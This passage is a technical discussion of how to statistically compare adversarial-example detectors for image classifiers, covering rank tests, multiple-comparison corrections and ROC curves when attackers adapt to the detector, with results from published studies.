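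### Rank tests across attacks

Evaluators sometimes try to generalize beyond the attacks they ran by treating each attack as one observation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Friedman test for comparing several classifiers on several data sets. In a comparison of detectors, attacks take the place of data sets. The evaluator ranks k detectors on each of N attacks and calculates each detector's mean rank, R_j. The test statistic is

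χ²_F = (12N / (k(k + 1))) · [Σ_j R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4].

If all the detectors are equally good, the Friedman statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of detectors. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use this approximation with more than ten data sets and more than five classifiers. Exact tables exist for smaller numbers.

For the earlier ranking of five detectors on four groups of attacks, χ²_F is 1.4 and the approximate p-value is 0.84, so LID's lead in mean rank could easily be due to chance.

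If the Friedman test does find a difference, a follow-up test looks for the detectors responsible. The Nemenyi test requires two mean ranks to differ by at least

CD = q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q is 2.728 for five detectors at the 5% level. With four attacks the critical difference is 3.05, out of a possible 4, and with ten attacks it is 1.93. Thousands of extra images would not lower it, because the sample size in this test is the number of attacks.

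Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the result of a follow-up test on the mean ranks of two methods can change when other methods are added to the comparison, as the ranking itself can. In one example, A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets by the same margin, and a test of A against B alone gives p = 1. After C, D and E are added, A and B have mean ranks of 2 and 3.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between A and B is now significant.

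The problem also occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets. They applied the mean-rank test to each of the ten possible groups of four classifiers that included both naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes. The test found a significant difference between these two in seven groups and none in the other three.

A researcher can create such a difference unintentionally by including weaker versions of a new detector, which may rank between it and an older one only when the new detector wins. A mean-rank test could have this problem on tables that list a detector's components as separate entries, as Yun and colleagues' tables do.

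Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods under comparison, such as the sign test, which counts wins, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the relative sizes of the differences. Both tests have little power when there are few attacks. If one detector wins on all five attacks in a comparison, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 in either test, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

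The larger problem is the selection of attacks, and changing the test does not solve it. Demšar's approach treats data sets as independent observations, but authors usually choose attacks because they are well known, easy to run or similar to those in earlier papers. If one detector beats another on six variants of FGSM, the sign test gives p = 0.031, although the six wins may provide no more evidence than one.

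There is also no obvious population of attacks to sample at random, since some future attackers will use unpublished methods. Tehabsim and colleagues say that their bootstrap intervals describe uncertainty within the observed families of attacks and do not measure performance on unseen ones. An evaluator can reasonably treat the list of attacks as fixed, use the image bootstrap to test differences on that list, and show how the ranking changes when each family is left out in turn.

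### Counting the comparisons

Five detectors form ten pairs. Testing every pair on each of ten attacks takes 100 tests, so if all the detectors were equally good, about five tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% for the 100 tests here. A gap must then be about 3.5 standard errors wide to be significant, instead of 2. Holm's procedure also keeps the chance of any false finding within 5%, but it can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

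Making fewer comparisons helps more. A researcher who proposes one detector doesn't need to test the other four against each other. If the researcher also chooses one combined measure before seeing the results, only four tests remain, and Bonferroni's level rises from 0.05% to 1.25%. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) similarly compares three models with one baseline by DeLong's test and applies Holm's correction to the three p-values.

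Counting only the significant wins is a poor substitute. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on all of 1,000 independent data sets, but not significantly on any one of them. Together the wins are overwhelming evidence, but the count of significant wins is zero. Ten small wins on ten attacks are much weaker evidence, because the attacks share their source images and one lucky set of images could produce all ten wins. The image bootstrap accounts for this by keeping all ten attacked versions of an image together.

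## ROC curves when the attacker adapts to the detector

To plot an ordinary ROC curve, the evaluator generates the adversarial examples once and varies the threshold while their scores stay fixed. But an attacker who knows the threshold can search for an example that the classifier mislabels and that scores just low enough to pass the detector. If the operator changes the threshold, the attacker can repeat the search against the new one.

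Suppose the attacker in the two-attack example can lower the score of any attack A example by up to 2 and still fool the classifier. The attacker lowers each score only as far as necessary. The last three columns give the TPR.

| Threshold | FPR | Fixed attack A | Examples made for a threshold of 1.645 | New attack for each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 91.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
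| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 69.1% |

At a threshold of 1.645, every example with an original score of up to 3.645 now passes. Most of these examples end up exactly at 1.645, so on a ROC curve drawn from the altered scores, the true positive rate would jump from 26% to 93% as the FPR rises from 5.0% to 6.7%. An operator who lowered the threshold to 1.5 would not get that improvement, because the attacker would aim for 1.5 instead.

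The last column gives the relevant curve for this attacker. Each point on the curve comes from a separate attack on the detector at that operating point. Here the curve matches the one for attack B, with an AUC of 0.760 instead of 0.983.

### Upper bounds on detection

In principle, one attack run could cover every threshold. Let m(x) be the lowest detector score of any successful adversarial example the threat model allows for image x. The best attack evades threshold t on that image exactly when m(x) ≤ t, so an attack that always reached m(x) would produce an ordinary ROC curve. Real attacks search for low scores, but the evaluator usually can't tell whether they have found the lowest one.

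An attack can fail to find an example that evades the detector even when one exists. The measured TPR is therefore an upper bound on the TPR against the best attack, as long as both attacks fool the classifier on the same images.

If a better attack fools the classifier on more images, the TPR can rise even though more of those images evade the detector. Robust accuracy, which is one minus the undetected success rate, avoids this problem.

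Evaluators can tighten the bound by combining attack runs. An example that evades the detector at one threshold also evades it at every higher threshold, so examples made for an FPR of 10% also work at 5%. If evaluators keep the lowest detector score among each image's successful examples, as in the per-example worst case, they get one curve for all the runs. On that curve, robust accuracy can't fall as the FPR rises.

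A loose upper bound on a detector's AUC under attack can put detectors in the wrong order. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class, using natural images from that class and attacked images from the others. They compared two CIFAR-10 detectors that differed in the step size of the attack used for training. Under one attack on the detectors, the first had an AUC of 0.987 and the second 0.997. Under another attack with more and smaller steps, the first had 0.989 and the second 0.885, which reversed their ranking.

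### The weight between two aims

Many adaptive attacks try both to fool the classifier and to lower the detector's score, with a weight that sets the relative importance of these aims. The weight that makes the attack strongest can depend on the detector's threshold.

Suppose clean scores follow N(0, 1). With a light weight on the detector, an attack fools the classifier on 95% of images, and its successful examples have scores that follow N(1, 1). With a heavy weight, it fools the classifier on only 60%, but the scores follow N(−1, 1). The undetected success rates are:

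| FPR | Light weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 60% |
| 25% | 35% | 57% |
| 50% | 15% | 50% |

An evaluator who chose the light weight at an FPR of 5% and kept it would report a robust accuracy of 85% at an FPR of 50%. The heavy weight reduces the robust accuracy at that FPR to 50%.

Yin and colleagues found that the curves for different attack objectives crossed in a similar way on CIFAR-10. An objective aimed at the detectors produced the strongest attacks over most of the range, but two standard classification objectives could produce stronger ones where the system accepted more than 90% of natural images. Most operators need this part of the curve, where the FPR is below 10%.

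Yun and colleagues tested three weights in an attack on RLT, their layer-inconsistency detector, with a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy at ten FPRs from 5% to 50%. Three of the ten are shown here:

| Weight on the detector's score | 5% FPR | 25% FPR | 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 51.2% | 73.0% |
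| 1 | 20.7% | 44.5% | 68.5% |

Here the curves do not cross, because a weight of 1 gives the lowest mean robust accuracy at all ten FPRs. But 1 was the largest weight tested, so a larger one might reduce it further.

The attack's objective does not include the threshold, so the ten results for each weight probably come from the same attacked images. An attack designed for the threshold that gives a 5% FPR could do better, since it would not need to keep lowering a score that is already below that threshold.

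The figures are also means over five runs. For a weight of 1 at 5% FPR, the standard deviation is 8 points. If the runs attacked the same detector, an attacker who kept the best result for each image would do better than the mean.

### Results over a range of thresholds

Yin and colleagues also plotted results over a range of "universal thresholds", each of which applies to all ten class detectors. In their plots, "TPR" means the share of natural images that the system accepts, and "FPR" means the undetected success rate.

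On MNIST, their system caught every successful example from an attack on the classifier alone, so the ROC curve for that fixed attack was perfect. The system was still vulnerable, and the most effective attack they tried on it targeted the classifier and the detectors together.

In a separate test, Yin and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of natural images and searched for the smallest perturbation that would pass the detector. The mean L2 distance was 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the best earlier detector. The earlier figures came from Carlini and Wagner's work, so the detectors did not face the same attack. A search that misses the smallest perturbation also makes a detector look stronger, and Yin and colleagues warn that their distances are imprecise.

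### Whether each detector faced its own attack

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that does not require a weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. The paper reports results at fixed false positive rates. Against four detectors, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with a detection rate of 0%.

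Yun and colleagues used this attack, Orthogonal-PGD, to compare RLT with five other detectors. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two L∞ budgets.

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 8/255, 5% FPR | ε = 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 28.2% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 46.0% | 0% | 38.0% |
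| SID | 6.9% | 23.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Trapdoor | 0% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

Orthogonal-PGD uses the gradients of the detector it attacks, so each row should reflect an attack on that detector's own score. It is less clear whether the attacks were equally thorough. At the larger budget and 5% FPR, RLT leads BEYOND by 20 points (33.7% to 13.8%). The weighted attack lowers RLT to 20.7%, which would reduce the lead to 7 points if BEYOND stayed at 13.8%. A second attack on BEYOND might lower its result too.

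The comparison at an FPR of 25% is weaker evidence. Yun and colleagues compare RLT's range of 44.5% to 54.3% with reported values of 19.5% for BEYOND and 19.0% for a method by Mao and colleagues, but they do not describe the attack that produced those two values. Most of RLT's lead over BEYOND also disappears when all three methods protect an adversarially trained classifier. RLT then has 94.0% to 95.4%, BEYOND 93.2% and Mao's method 75.1%.

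RLT also has a robust accuracy of 97.6% at 5% FPR under SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients. But SimBA used only the classifier's outputs, not the detector's score, so this result doesn't show how well RLT works against an attacker who adapts to it.

*Learning to Verify* has a clearer design, in which every competing detector is tested against an attack on its own score. The proposed detector is a second network, the verifier, whose score is high when it gives little probability to the classifier's predicted class. The four competitors use the classifier's highest probability, an "energy" score based on all its outputs, a Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on its internal activations.

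The next table gives the TPR at 5% FPR, followed by the bypass rate, which is the share of successful examples that the detector accepts.

| Dataset | Verifier, L∞ PGD | Verifier, Carlini-Wagner L2 | Four competitors, L∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% / 57.2% | 2.7% / 95.6% | 0–0.6% / 98.0–100% |
| SVHN | 41.7% / 56.9% | 2.4% / 94.5% | 0–2.4% / 97.0–98.6% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% / 51.3% | 62.0% / 37.6% | 0–0.2% / 99.7–100% |

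The two rates do not add up to 100% because the rule for accepting images uses a different threshold for each predicted class. The rule's actual FPR was between 5.1% and 5.6%. Subtracting the predicted class's threshold from each score would let all classes share a threshold of zero.

The verifier clearly outperforms the other detectors under the L∞ attack, though it still misses more than half of the successful adversarial examples. Under the L2 attack, it fails almost completely on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The comparison with the other detectors covers only L∞ PGD, so it does not show which detector is best under L2.

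The attacks also had to produce a particular wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could choose the easiest one to produce, so the real bypass rates could be higher.

Most of the verifier's lead comes from training on adaptive attacks. In an ablation without that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and its bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The competing detectors had no such training, so the comparison is stronger evidence for training a detector on adaptive attacks than for using this particular score.

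The competitors' AUCs on CIFAR-10 were between 0.6% and 3.0%. AUCs this low would let an operator detect a fixed attack by flagging unusually low scores, but an adaptive attacker would respond by aiming for ordinary scores.

### Whether rankings from fixed attacks survive

A nearly perfect result against a fixed attack is weak evidence of how well a detector will do once the attacker adapts. RLT's robust accuracy was 99.3% under ordinary PGD but 20.7% under the weighted adaptive attack, both at a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%.

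Small differences between detectors can also grow or reverse when the attacker adapts. On CIFAR-10, RLT beat BEYOND by about one point of AUC against fixed FGSM and AutoAttack attacks. Under the adaptive attack Orthogonal-PGD at 5% FPR, BEYOND led by 13 points at the small budget, and RLT led by 20 at the large one.

RLT's two components provide another test. RT measures how poorly the network's final layer predicts its earlier layers, and LT measures how unstable the classifier's output is under small transformations of the image. Yun and colleagues attacked each score directly:

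| Score | Mean AUC, five fixed attacks | Robust accuracy at 50% FPR, weighted attack | Robust accuracy at 50% FPR, Orthogonal-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 96.4% | 75.6% | 56.2% |
| LT | 98.1% | 46.5% | 55.3% |

LT slightly outperforms RT on the fixed attacks but trails it by 29 points under the weighted attack. RT also beats the combined RLT score there, which has a robust accuracy of 68.5%. Orthogonal-PGD gives a different order, with RLT at 80.8% and its two components nearly tied. Ranking each score by its lower result under the two adaptive attacks puts RLT first at 68.5%, RT second at 56.2% and LT last at 46.5%. Testing with only one of these attacks would have missed part of this order.

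### The record of detectors under adaptive testing

Detectors have performed poorly against attacks designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017, and six were much less effective than believed even against attacks that were not adapted to them. Against adapted attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of the MNIST adversarial examples that were not adapted to it. An attack on the classifier and detector together succeeded every time, and the average L2 perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious attack objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

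By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, but many of these evaluations were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, including Yin and colleagues' asymmetrical adversarial training. Tramèr's team chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, and not all were detectors, so the result doesn't show how often new detectors fail.

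One of the detectors, The Odds are Odd, compares the classifier's outputs with and without random noise. A first attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and an improved version that accounted for the noise reduced it to 0%. If the evaluation had stopped at the first attack, 17% would have looked like the detector's robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks must be tuned by hand. This makes detectors hard to rank, since one can come first because its evaluator spent less time attacking it. Readers can judge this risk if the evaluator reports which attacks each detector faced and how much each attack was tuned.

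### The case for fixed attacks

Fixed-attack curves are still useful for measuring how well a detector performs against attackers who do not know it exists or do not try to evade it. They are also easier to compare fairly, because the evaluator can give every detector the same adversarial examples.

Some attackers know the type of detector but not its exact parameters. Carlini and Wagner model such an attacker as one who trains a similar detector, attacks it, and tries the resulting examples on the real one. This test is informative only if the detector withstands unadapted attacks but fails against an attacker who knows everything about it. Otherwise, the result of one of those two tests already determines the outcome.

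Fixed attacks also work as a first screen. An adaptive attacker can always choose a fixed attack, so a detector that fails against one also fails against the best adaptive attack. This justifies rejecting detectors that miss a minimum standard, but not keeping only those with the highest scores. An operator who can tolerate an undetected success rate of at most 10% can reject a detector that lets through 20% of attacked images from a fixed attack without testing it further. But the operator should not reject a detector that lets through 3% because another lets through only 1%, since their order could reverse when the attacker adapts.
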